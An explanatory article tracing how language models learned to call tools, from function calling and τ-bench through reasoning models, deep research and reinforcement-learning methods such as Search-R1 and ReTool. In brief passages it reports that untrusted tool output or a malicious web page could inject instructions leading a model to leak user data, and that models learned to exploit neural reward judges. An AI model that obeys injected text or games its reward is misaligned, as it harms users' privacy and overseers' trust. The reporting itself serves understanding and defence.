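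3. The program runs the query, gets 5200 and sends a third request with this result added. The model now returns ordinary text, saying that revenue is $7,500 and 44% above the average. The program finds no call in it and shows it to the user.

The cycle is the same as before. In *OpenAI*, a blog post about the release, Willison called it "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". The developer no longer had to write worked examples, set a stop sequence or extract an action from free text. The text parser didn't necessarily disappear, though. Anthropic's documentation from 2025 shows that its servers use regular expressions, a kind of text pattern, to read the model's calls. The parsing that had been fragile in LangChain was now handled by the model's provider, which could train the model and write the parser together.

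### Parallel calls and tool-choice settings

In November 2023, OpenAI released models that could return several calls in one message. Its example was a request to open a car window and turn off the air conditioning. For the revenue question above, the database query doesn't depend on the calculator's result, so the model could return both calls at once. The program could then run them together and send back both results, which cuts the three requests to two. In Anthropic's API, each call has an identifier, which the program attaches to the matching result.

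The model chooses whether to group calls this way, but the caller can prevent it. Models differ in how often they do it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was less likely to make parallel calls even when the caller allowed them. As a workaround, Anthropic suggested a "batch tool", a single tool whose arguments contain several other calls.

OpenAI's first version of function calling let the caller require the model to call a particular function. OpenAI later added a setting that requires the model to call a function but lets it choose which one. Anthropic offered the same settings under slightly different names.

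| Effect on the model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May answer or call tools | `auto` | `auto` |
| Must not call a tool | `none` | `none` |
| Must call at least one tool | `required` | `any` |
| Must call a named tool | the function's name | `tool`, with a name |

According to Anthropic's documentation, its server forced a tool call by writing the beginning of the model's reply so that the only natural continuation was a call. The model couldn't write any reasoning first, even if the user asked for it. A developer who wanted reasoning before the call had to leave the setting on `auto` and ask for the tool in the prompt. Forced calls were also incompatible with Claude's extended thinking, and later models had restrictions on this setting too.

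### Calls that must fit the schema

Function calling made well-formed calls more likely but didn't guarantee them. Willison recalls that the output usually matched the schema, but that developers could never rule out a reply that wasn't valid JSON. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced a `strict` setting that guarantees the output will match the schema in nearly all cases. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the method, constrained decoding.

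A language model can normally produce any token in its vocabulary at any point. With `strict` on, OpenAI's servers convert the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After every token, the program running the model works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, once the model has written `{"measure": "` in a call to `query_sales`, it can continue only with the beginning of `average_monthly_revenue` or `total_revenue`. OpenAI chose a type of grammar that can describe structures nested to any depth, because simpler methods may fail to match the brackets in such structures.

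On OpenAI's test of complicated schemas, the GPT-4 model released with function calling in June 2023 scored below 40%. A new version of GPT-4o, trained on such schemas, scored 93% on its own and 100% when a program constrained its output to fit the schema. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. Open-source tools had already constrained the output of downloadable models in the same way.

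The guarantee covers only the form of a call. A valid call can still request `total_revenue` when the user wants the monthly average. A reply can also break the schema if it is cut off by the token limit or if the model refuses an unsafe request. When OpenAI introduced the feature, it didn't work with parallel calls.

### What stayed in the caller's code

Between 2021 and 2024, developers trained models to format a tool call, choose the tool and fill in the arguments. Formatting improved the most visibly, because a program can check it. The evidence of improvement in the other two is weaker. OpenAI said in November 2023 that GPT-4 Turbo was more likely to fill in the right arguments, but published no figures. Anthropic warned that its smaller Haiku models might guess a missing argument, while its larger ones more often asked the user. It also told developers using its models that a detailed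 description of each tool was by far the most important factor in performance.

The caller's program still ran the loop, set its limits and built the context. OpenAI advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase. It also warned that text returned by an untrusted tool could contain instructions that lead the model to take unintended actions.

Developers could hand some of this work to OpenAI's Assistants API, released in November 2023, which stored the conversation on OpenAI's servers and kept it within the context window. OpenAI's code then decided what stayed in context instead of the developer's code, but the model still didn't make that decision.

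### Testing the result: τ-bench

Earlier tests of function calling mostly gave the model a complete request and checked whether it produced the right call. A customer-service agent has a harder job, because it must find out what the customer wants over several messages while following company rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can do this. Yao had also led the work on ReAct, and the τ-bench team worked at Sierra, which makes customer-service agents.

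The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent receives a written policy and 13 to 15 tools, such as tools for looking up and cancelling orders. At each step the agent either calls a tool or writes to the customer, and the harness stops it after 30 actions.

Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions so that only one final state of the database is correct under the policy. At the end, a program compares the database with that state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. This makes scoring quick and objective, but it can miss policy violations along the way, such as returning the right item without first getting the customer's consent.

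GPT-4o did best, solving 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus solved 44.2% and 34.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 20.0% and 10.8%. With the leading models, native function calling always beat a ReAct-style text format, which supports the case for training models to call functions. Yao and colleagues also gave function-calling models a "think" tool for writing down their reasoning between actions. It didn't help, and they suggest this may be because most of the models hadn't been trained to reason that way.

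A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task has *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

`C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

where `C(n, k)` is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%, and pass^8 is zero. The more common measure, pass@k, asks for only one success among the *k* attempts, so it rises as *k* grows.

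For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, pass^8 was below 25%. Given GPT-4o's 61.2% success rate, pass^8 would have been about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard, and 61.2% if GPT-4o had always solved some tasks and never solved the others. The measured value lies between these because GPT-4o solved some tasks reliably, but on many others the outcome varied with the wording of the conversation, even though the customer's goal and the database were the same.

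The researchers read 40 failed retail conversations. Four failed because of errors in the customer's instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent used a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. For example, it picked the wrong lamp from a long list of options. In 25% it made the wrong kind of decision, often by breaking a rule. One customer wanted to exchange two items. The policy allowed only one use of the exchange tool per order, so the agent had to collect all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged the first item right away and could no longer exchange the second. In the remaining 19%, the agent completed only part of a longer request.

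All of these calls could have passed a schema check. A better format would not have made GPT-4o wait for the second item, and the policy was already in its context. Removing the policy from the prompt lowered its score on the retail tasks by only 4.4 points, which suggests that it mostly relied on common sense for those tasks. Its score fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive.

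### Later scores

Later models do much better on the retail tasks. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a website's compilation of published scores, listed Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026 with 91.9%. The available figures for 2025 models suggest slower progress on the airline tasks. Wizwand's *Agentic Tool Calling on Tau (Domain Scores)* gives OpenAI's o3 70.4% on retail and 52% on airline, and GPT-5 78.3% and 44%. Compilations like these can mix harnesses and editions of the benchmark, so small gaps between models mean little. They also report average success, and a model that averages 91.9% could have a pass^8 as low as 51%, which is what it would score if every task were equally hard.

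*J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that even after revisions some of the original tasks are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome, and that the way of combining scores overrates some models. Princeton's team withdrew one set of results from its *TAU-bench Airline Leaderboard* because the harness had included test tasks among its examples. The team has since stopped adding new models so that it can work on measuring reliability. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). In these tasks the customer also has tools, so the agent must also talk the customer through using them.

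### Workflows and agents

Developers had a reason to keep some decisions in code because agents were unreliable. In December 2024, the Anthropic engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, who distinguished fixed workflows from model-directed agents, advised developers to use the simplest design that works. They wrote that a single model call with retrieved documents and examples is enough for many applications.

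A workflow for the revenue question could always run the calculation and the database query, then ask the model only to write the comparison. It would cost little to run and be predictable, but it couldn't answer a question about staff costs. Customer messages vary more, so a workflow might use the model to sort them into refunds, technical problems and general questions, with a separate prompt and set of tools for each. The line between workflows and agents is not always clear, since Schluntz and Zhang also classify a design as a workflow when a central model decides how to split up the task.

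Schluntz and Zhang argue for simplicity because agents can be expensive and slow, and their errors can compound. An agent may call the model many times for one task, and each step builds on the result of the last. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the run succeeds about 60% of the time. Handling some of those steps in fixed code removes their share of the risk. Schluntz and Zhang also found that ready-made frameworks could hide the prompts and responses, which made mistakes harder to trace.

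Schluntz and Zhang base this advice on work with dozens of teams and give no measurements. The τ-bench results fit their concern about consistency, but Yao and colleagues didn't test a workflow on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether a workflow would have done better. Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents for open-ended problems where a developer can't predict the number of steps, such as fixing a bug that may involve any number of files. They also recommend testing these agents thoroughly in a sandbox.

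Developers can also prevent errors by designing tools differently. Anthropic's coding agent kept getting file paths wrong after it changed folders, because the tool accepted paths relative to the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to always require full paths, and the errors stopped without any change to the model.

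## Late 2024 to early 2025: reasoning models that think before they use tools

Models failed customer-service tasks on τ-bench mostly because of poor judgement, which function calling did little to improve. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to write a long chain of thought before answering, which targeted judgement more directly.

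OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned from this training to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one isn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. It also published little about how the training worked, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time.

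### What outcome rewards taught

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of similar training in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model that had only learned to continue text. They trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and fixed rules scored each one:

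`Reward = Reward_accuracy + Reward_format`

The first term depended on the final answer, and the second on whether the model had marked off its reasoning from the rest of the response. Nothing scored the quality of the reasoning. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made responses more probable if they scored above their group's average. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to judge responses to these problems because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

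Training raised the accuracy of the resulting model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME problems. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives, although the researchers had given it no examples of how to do so. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model reconsidered a step. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

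These habits probably came partly from the starting model's earlier training, which included a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think this training let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the final model, R1, the researchers added several thousand examples of more readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

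Neither o1-preview nor R1 could use tools at first. According to OpenAI (2024), o1-preview launched without web browsing, file uploads, or function calling in its API. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes the documentation's guidance that developers who needed function calling should stay with GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues write that R1 "cannot leverage tools, such as search engines and calculators". They expected to fix this in the next version, since an environment for training tool use is "not hard to build".

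Two of DeepSeek's other findings suggest that training R1 to use tools would take some work. The company had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's previous model. Worked examples in the prompt also consistently made R1 worse. DeepSeek didn't test this on tool use, but ReAct had relied on such examples to get a model to use tools.

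According to Sang and colleagues, planning moved into the model before tool use did in this period. This planning was limited because it happened entirely in the model's own text. R1's training could reward it for recovering from a wrong step in a calculation, but not from a search that returned nothing useful.

OpenAI added function calling to o1 on 17 December 2024, along with a `reasoning_effort` setting that lets the caller influence how long the model thinks. OpenAI (2024) reported that the new version scored 73.5% on τ-bench's retail tasks and 54.2% on its airline tasks. GPT-4o had scored 61.2% and 35.2% in the original τ-bench tests, but different teams ran the two sets of tests, so part of the gap may come from the harness. OpenAI described the model as a "new post-trained version" but did not say whether the extra training included tool calls.

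### Search-o1: queries inside the chain of thought

A reasoning model without tools can still write as if it had them. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model was unsure about a genetics term, wrote that it would look it up quickly, and then went straight on to its own definition. On a set of hard science questions, it used "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average.

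Li and colleagues gave this model a search engine without training it any further. Their system works in four steps:

1. The prompt explains that the model can search by writing a query between two special markers.
2. When the closing marker appears, the harness pauses generation and sends the query to Bing, which returns up to ten documents.
3. In a separate run, the same model reads the documents together with the query and the reasoning so far, and extracts what is useful.
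4. The harness inserts this extract into the chain of thought, and the model continues from there.

For example, one question requires the model to count the carbon atoms in the product of a three-step reaction. The model needs the structure of an unfamiliar compound, so it writes a search query and gets back a short description instead of ten web pages. Li and colleagues added the third step, which condenses the pages, because long documents disrupted the reasoning. They suspect that training focused on reasoning had weakened the model's ability to read long texts.

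The Search-o1 paper compared its method with three other ways of using QwQ-32B-Preview. In the first, the model could not search. In the second, the harness searched once for the original question and put ten documents in the context. In the third, the model could search while reasoning, but it read short snippets and chose which pages to open in full, with no separate run to condense those pages. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

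| Method | Science (GPQA) | Mathematics (AIME) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.1 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 53.8 |
| One search at the start | 58.6 | 50.0 | 24.1 | 34.2 | 65.6 |
| Search while reasoning | 61.6 | 56.7 | 26.8 | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Search-o1 | 63.6 | 56.7 | 33.0 | 45.2 | 63.4 |

The largest gain was on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. For TriviaQA, where one fact is often enough, a single search at the start worked better. The gains on the harder reasoning tests were small, at 11 of 198 questions on GPQA and one of 30 problems on AIME. In coding, search lowered the model's score unless the results were condensed, and condensing them only brought the score back to its no-search level. The search methods also had an advantage, because the researchers substituted the model's no-search answer whenever a run with search ended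 without an answer.

Learning to reason probably hadn't made QwQ much better at searching. Li and colleagues also tested the third method with Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. It scored 44.6% on HotpotQA, slightly above QwQ's 43.0%. On GPQA, QwQ did gain more from this kind of search (3.5 points compared with 1.5), but it had most of its lead over the ordinary model even without search.

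### Two products called deep research

In December 2024, Google released Deep Research, which searches the web over many rounds and then writes a report. Sang and colleagues write that its early versions relied on "a carefully engineered pipeline" to manage the searches and the writing. They don't describe the pipeline's steps, and as outside researchers they may not have known them in detail.

OpenAI launched its own deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025, using a version of its o3 model that was not yet public. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI trained this model with "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks", using the same methods as for o1. The model learned to search in many steps, and to backtrack or change direction in response to what it found. A request took 5 to 30 minutes.

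OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report published three weeks later, adds some detail. OpenAI made new sets of browsing tasks, on which the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code in a sandbox. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. Another reasoning model graded the responses against the answers or rubrics. Rubrics can be used to reward a research report, which has no single right answer, but they make the reward depend on a model's judgement. Guo and colleagues had avoided this for R1's reasoning problems. OpenAI did not disclose the number of tasks or the reward formula.

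WebGPT had learned to browse mainly from human demonstrations. For deep research, reinforcement learning was the main method OpenAI described.

At launch, deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1 and 13.0% for the best o3-mini setting. Only deep research could browse the web and use Python, so the gap combines the effects of the tools, a newer model and the new training. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing and other tools, it scored 67.4% with one attempt per question, a little above the previous best of 63.6%. The answers to GAIA had leaked widely online, so OpenAI blocked several websites during the test.

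OpenAI also reported that the model did better on expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. It warned that the model still invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty. Testers found that its chain of thought sometimes referred to tools it didn't have.

The model chose its searches, but OpenAI's code still limited them. For example, OpenAI did not let it construct arbitrary web addresses, because a malicious page might trick it into sending a user's private data in the address. OpenAI says that since February 2026, users have been able to restrict searches to sites they trust and interrupt a run to redirect it.

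### Reasoning interrupted by a tool call

Developers who wanted a reasoning model to use their own tools had to use an API. Each tool call in the API ends one run of the model, and the next run starts from whatever the caller sends back.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could write out "extended thinking" before its response. The caller set a token budget for this thinking, which was a target and not a strict limit. When Claude used tools, it thought once, before the first call. After each result, it either called another tool or answered. Anthropic states that it would not think again until the user sent a new message.

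The caller had to return the thinking block unchanged, together with the tool result. Each block carried a cryptographic signature so Anthropic's servers could verify that Claude had written it. Anthropic explained that Claude pauses mid-response when it calls a tool and needs its earlier reasoning to continue. Once the user sent a new message, the API removed the thinking from earlier turns.

In the revenue example, suppose the model thinks before querying the database that the shop closed for a month last year, so if the average looks low, it should query again without that month. The database returns 5200. If the API or the caller has discarded the model's thoughts, the context contains the question, the query and the number, but not the thought about the closed month. The model may then report that revenue is 44% above average without checking, or use tokens working out the problem again.

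Claude 3.7 avoided this failure because the doubt was still in its context. But if the result came with a note that the figure was in euros, the thoughts written before the call would not cover this, and Claude would have no second block of thinking to deal with it. It could work through the problem in its visible reply, or go on to the next call or the answer.

When a provider hides the chain of thought, as OpenAI did with o1, the caller can't send it back after a tool call. The reasoning carries over only if the provider stores it or supplies it in some other form.

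### The "think" tool

In March 2025 Anthropic published a simple way to let Claude reason between calls. The developer defines a tool called `think` with one argument, a piece of text called `thought`. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reproduces the definition and comments, "This tool does nothing at all." In the revenue example, Claude might call it like this:

```
{
  "name": "think",
  "input": {
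    "thought": "The average is in euros but the total is in
    dollars. I need an exchange rate before I compare them."
  }
}
```

The harness has nothing to run, so it returns an acknowledgement and calls the model again, with the thought now in the context like any other tool call. Thoughts in ReAct worked the same way, but ReAct's usual format required one before every action, whereas here Claude decides when to write one.

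Anthropic tested the "think" tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench. On the airline tasks, it compared four set-ups: no thinking aid, extended thinking, the tool alone, and the tool with a prompt containing examples of how to reason about customer requests. The success rate rose from 37.0% with no aid to 57.0% with the tool and prompt. The tool alone and extended thinking did about equally well, but worse than the combination. On the retail tasks, the tool raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2% without a special prompt. The improvements also held for pass^k, τ-bench's measure of consistency, up to k = 5.

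The 20-point gain on the airline tasks can't be attributed to the tool alone, because Anthropic didn't test the special prompt without the tool. The examples in the prompt may account for much of the gain. The retail result is a cleaner test, and the gain there was 2.9 points. Yao and colleagues had suggested that their own "think" tool didn't help because most of their models weren't trained for it. Anthropic's results are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

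Anthropic also added a version of the tool to its setup for SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Over 30 runs with the tool and 144 without, it measured an average improvement of 1.6%. It found no benefit for tasks that needed only one call, or several calls that could run at the same time. Anthropic later wrote in a note at the top of its post that extended thinking had improved, and that it now recommended that feature over a separate "think" tool in most cases.

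## 2025: how reinforcement learning trains tool calls into reasoning

The leading companies disclose little about how they train models to use tools, as OpenAI's brief account of deep research shows. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) make a similar complaint about Alibaba's Qwen-Math models.

In the spring of 2025, several academic groups and the Chinese company ByteDance published their own methods in much more detail. They trained open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their papers explain how a reward for the right answer can teach a model to call tools, and where such training fails. They can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models the same way. By September, the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) called reasoning with tools "a baseline feature of advanced agentic models".

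### One rollout with a search engine

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to search Wikipedia while they reason. One of their questions asks in which city and state the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born. A model that they had trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model trained with search got it right, in a run that follows the same steps as a training rollout:

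1. The model writes that it needs to identify the singer. It then writes the query "Curious fragrance information" between a pair of search tags.
2. The closing tag stops generation. The harness extracts the query, fetches three passages and appends them to the context. One of them names Britney Spears.
3. The model continues from the longer text and searches for Spears's birthplace. A passage gives it as McComb, Mississippi.
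4. The model searches a third time, for the location of McComb, although it has already read the name of the state.
5. The model writes "McComb, Mississippi" between answer tags, which ends the run. In training, a program would now compare this with the official answer and give a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

The prompt explains the tags and tells the model that it can search as many times as it wants, but the harness allows only four actions, including the answer. A model that searches four times therefore cannot answer and scores 0. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and counts this as an action too.

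Rollouts with a code interpreter work the same way. The model writes a program, generation pauses while a sandbox runs it, and the model continues from the output. The sandbox also returns error messages, so the model can correct its code and try again.

Up to this point the loop is much like Search-o1's, but here each batch of scored rollouts also changes the model's parameters.

### Why the tool's output stays out of the loss

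Training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in a rollout, but the model didn't write all of them. In the Curious example, much of the text came from Wikipedia. If training treated all the tokens alike, a good score would make the model more likely to write Wikipedia's description of the fragrance, which it doesn't need to do because the harness always supplies the passage. The model might even learn to invent search results, which ReAct had needed a stop sequence to prevent. A bad score would make an accurate passage less probable just because the model had misread it.

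Researchers therefore apply a mask, which is 1 for every token the model wrote and 0 for every token from the tool. This excludes the tool's tokens from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The tokens remain in the context, so the model still learns how to respond to them.

Jin and colleagues measured the mask's effect on seven sets of questions. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it, and the mask helped on every set. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it, but did slightly better without it on two of the harder sets. Li, Zou and Liu also mask the output of their code interpreter, which they say makes training more stable because it stops the model from trying to memorize particular outputs.

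### From scores to advantages

The training algorithm also has to decide how much a score should count. A correct answer means little on a question the model always gets right, and a lot on one it usually gets wrong. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, therefore runs the same question several times and compares the results. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*, the advantage of rollout *i* is

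`A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)`

where std is the standard deviation. Every token the model wrote in that rollout gets the same advantage. Training then looks for the parameters θ that maximize

`J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_t m_it · min(ρ_it·A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i) ] − β·KL`

*m* is the mask, and *n* is the number of tokens the model wrote in the rollout. The ratio ρ is the probability the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it generated the rollout. Training can increase *J* by making a token more probable if its advantage is positive, or less probable if its advantage is negative. The `clip` function keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε at 0.2, the value in Search-R1, making a token with a positive advantage more than 20% more probable in one round of updates doesn't increase *J* any further. The last term, which is weighted by β and which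 some researchers leave out, penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose the model attempts the Curious question four times. Two rollouts search for the fragrance and then for the singer's birthplace, and both score 1. One answers Houston without searching, and one answers after a single vague search that finds nothing useful. Both of these answers are wrong and score 0. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation would give ±0.87.) Training makes the two good pairs of searches more probable, and the guess and the vague query less probable. The model learns to search, even though the reward doesn't score searching, because searching went with correct answers.

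Suppose the question is which state Houston is in. The model knows this, and all four rollouts answer Texas after 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches. The rewards are all 1, so no rollout is better than average and all the advantages are zero. (Real code adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from this group and isn't penalized for its needless searches. Training on questions like the one about Curious can even make such searches more common. The extra search for McComb's location was part of a successful rollout, so in a group with some failures it would have received the same positive advantage as the rest of that rollout.

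An obvious remedy is to charge for each call. The table shows what happens with a charge of 0.1.

| Question | Searches | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious, no charge | 2, 2, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Houston, no charge | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Houston, with charge | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Curious, with charge | 2, 2, 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0, −0.1 | +1.00, +1.00, −0.88, −1.11 |
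| A question all four get wrong, with charge | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

The penalty makes little difference on the Curious question, because the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is much larger. On the Houston question, the penalty alone determines the advantages. The rewards differ by at most 0.2, but dividing by their small standard deviation turns this into advantages larger than those for getting the Curious question right. Reducing the penalty wouldn't weaken its effect in such a group, since even a penalty of 0.001 would give the same advantages. Without the division, the advantages would be only +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1.

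The last row is more worrying because the model may learn not to search on the questions it finds hardest. If every attempt fails, the penalty for searching gives the attempts that didn't search a higher reward than those that did. Applying the penalty only to correct answers would avoid this.

Many researchers use PPO, an older algorithm, instead of GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from any point in a rollout, so tokens in the same rollout can get different advantages. Jin and colleagues tried both and found that GRPO learned faster but its rewards collapsed in long runs. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model, which had learned only to continue text, PPO averaged 43.1% and GRPO 35.0%. Starting from the version already trained to follow instructions, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 39.6% compared with 38.5%. They also ran GRPO on the base model with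 only one rollout per question, which removes the comparison within the group. This averaged 41.0%, compared with 35.0% for groups of five, so comparing rollouts in groups can't be essential for learning to search.

### What the training achieved

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance model trained to write code while solving mathematics problems. ReTool differs from Search-R1 and ToRL mainly in using a larger model and training it on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

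| | Search-R1 | ToRL | ReTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Wikipedia search | Python interpreter | Python interpreter |
| Starting models | Qwen2.5, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output |
| Training questions | Two sets of factual questions, including HotpotQA | 28,740 competition mathematics problems | Mathematics problems |
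| Worked examples of tool use first | No | No | Yes |
| Main algorithm | PPO | GRPO | PPO |
| Reward, right or wrong | 1 or 0 | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| Limit per rollout | 4 actions | 1 call by default | About 16,000 tokens |

Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with several other ways of using the same models and the same copy of Wikipedia. With the 7-billion-parameter model, searching once before answering averaged 30.4% over the seven question sets. Search-o1, which relies on a prompt, averaged 20.6%. Reinforcement learning on the same questions without search gave 27.6%, and Search-R1 gave 43.1%. Search-o1 and Search-R1 both let the model search while it reasons, so the gap between them is good evidence that training matters, not just access to the tool. The Search-R1 model also did well on five question sets that were not part of its training.

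Smaller models benefited less. The best 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, trained with GRPO, averaged 33.6%, compared with 27.0% for a single search before answering. On one set of multi-step questions, the version that started from the 3-billion-parameter base model got 8.8% right, while prompting with Search-o1 got 32.0%. *ReSearch* (2025), released the same month as Search-R1, also trained models to search without giving them reasoning steps to imitate, using GRPO.

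On the 2024 AIME, ToRL's 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3%, about 14 points higher than a model trained the same way without an interpreter and 17 points higher than Alibaba's own tool-using model of that size. But the exam has only 30 problems, and the researchers ran the model once on each, so each problem is worth 3.3 points and a score of 43.3% means 13 correct answers.

Feng and colleagues tested their models 32 times on each AIME problem, which gives a more reliable average. They also show how much each part of the training contributed:

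| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0% |
| Worked examples with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning with code | 67.0% |

Reinforcement learning therefore added 26 points to the score the model had reached by training on the examples. It took 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the version without code. Steps that use tools are slower, so fewer steps doesn't necessarily mean less time. In ToRL's set-up, an average step took 118 seconds without tool calls and 237 seconds when the model could make one call per answer.

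By the end of training, the ReTool model wrote code for almost 98% of the problems, its programs were nearly five times as long as at the start, and it called the interpreter earlier in its reasoning. Its responses shrank by 40%, from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, which Feng and colleagues attribute to programs replacing longer written calculations.

An interpreter can hurt a model that hasn't learned to use it. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 51.9% of a set of competition problems in plain text but only 18.0% when it could run code.

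### Worked examples first, or not

Feng and colleagues made their worked examples from existing written solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts and DeepSeek-R1 first removed invalid solutions. The researchers then used a prompt to rewrite each remaining solution, replacing any calculation that a program could do better with code and its output. They checked the format of the results and discarded those with wrong answers. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to imitate these examples before reinforcement learning began.

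Moonshot applied the same combination on a larger scale to Kimi K2, released in July 2025, using synthetic transcripts and, according to Sang and colleagues, several stages of reinforcement learning. Such transcripts give a model its first practice with correctly formatted calls, so some of its early rollouts succeed. These successes matter because GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails.

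However, the examples may restrict what the model tries later. Xue and colleagues skipped them, and their 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% on AIME 2024, lower than ReTool's 67.0%. They argue that their model kept a wider range of strategies. By Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count, 46.5% of its correct answers built up a solution over several programs and 38.0% corrected an error along the way, compared with 18.9% and 25.8% for ReTool. The two models also differed in their starting point and training data, so neither the difference in scores nor the difference in strategies can be attributed to the examples alone.

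### Why training with several calls collapses

ToRL limited the model to a single call, which avoided the instability that several calls can cause. Xue and colleagues wanted Qwen2.5-7B to write several programs in a row, using the output of each in the next. With one program per answer, training went smoothly. With up to five and no other changes, the gradients (which determine how far each update moves the parameters) repeatedly shot up and performance collapsed. At its best, this model scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, below the 22.1% reached by training without any tool.

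The researchers trace the problem to the tool's output, which often looks so unlike the model's own writing that the model gives it a very low probability. The mask keeps these tokens out of the loss, but the model still has to continue from them. Its own text then becomes more erratic and includes tokens that it considers very unlikely. These go into the context for the next turn and make later text even stranger. In one rollout, the model wrote normally in its first turn and produced nonsense by the fourth.

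Unlikely tokens can cause very large updates. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.0001, and an update for other tokens raises this to 0.001, so the ratio ρ is 10. If the rollout failed and its advantage is −1, the objective takes the smaller of −10 and the clipped value of −1.2, which is −10. Clipping has no effect when the ratio rises and the advantage is negative, so a single unlikely token can dominate the update.

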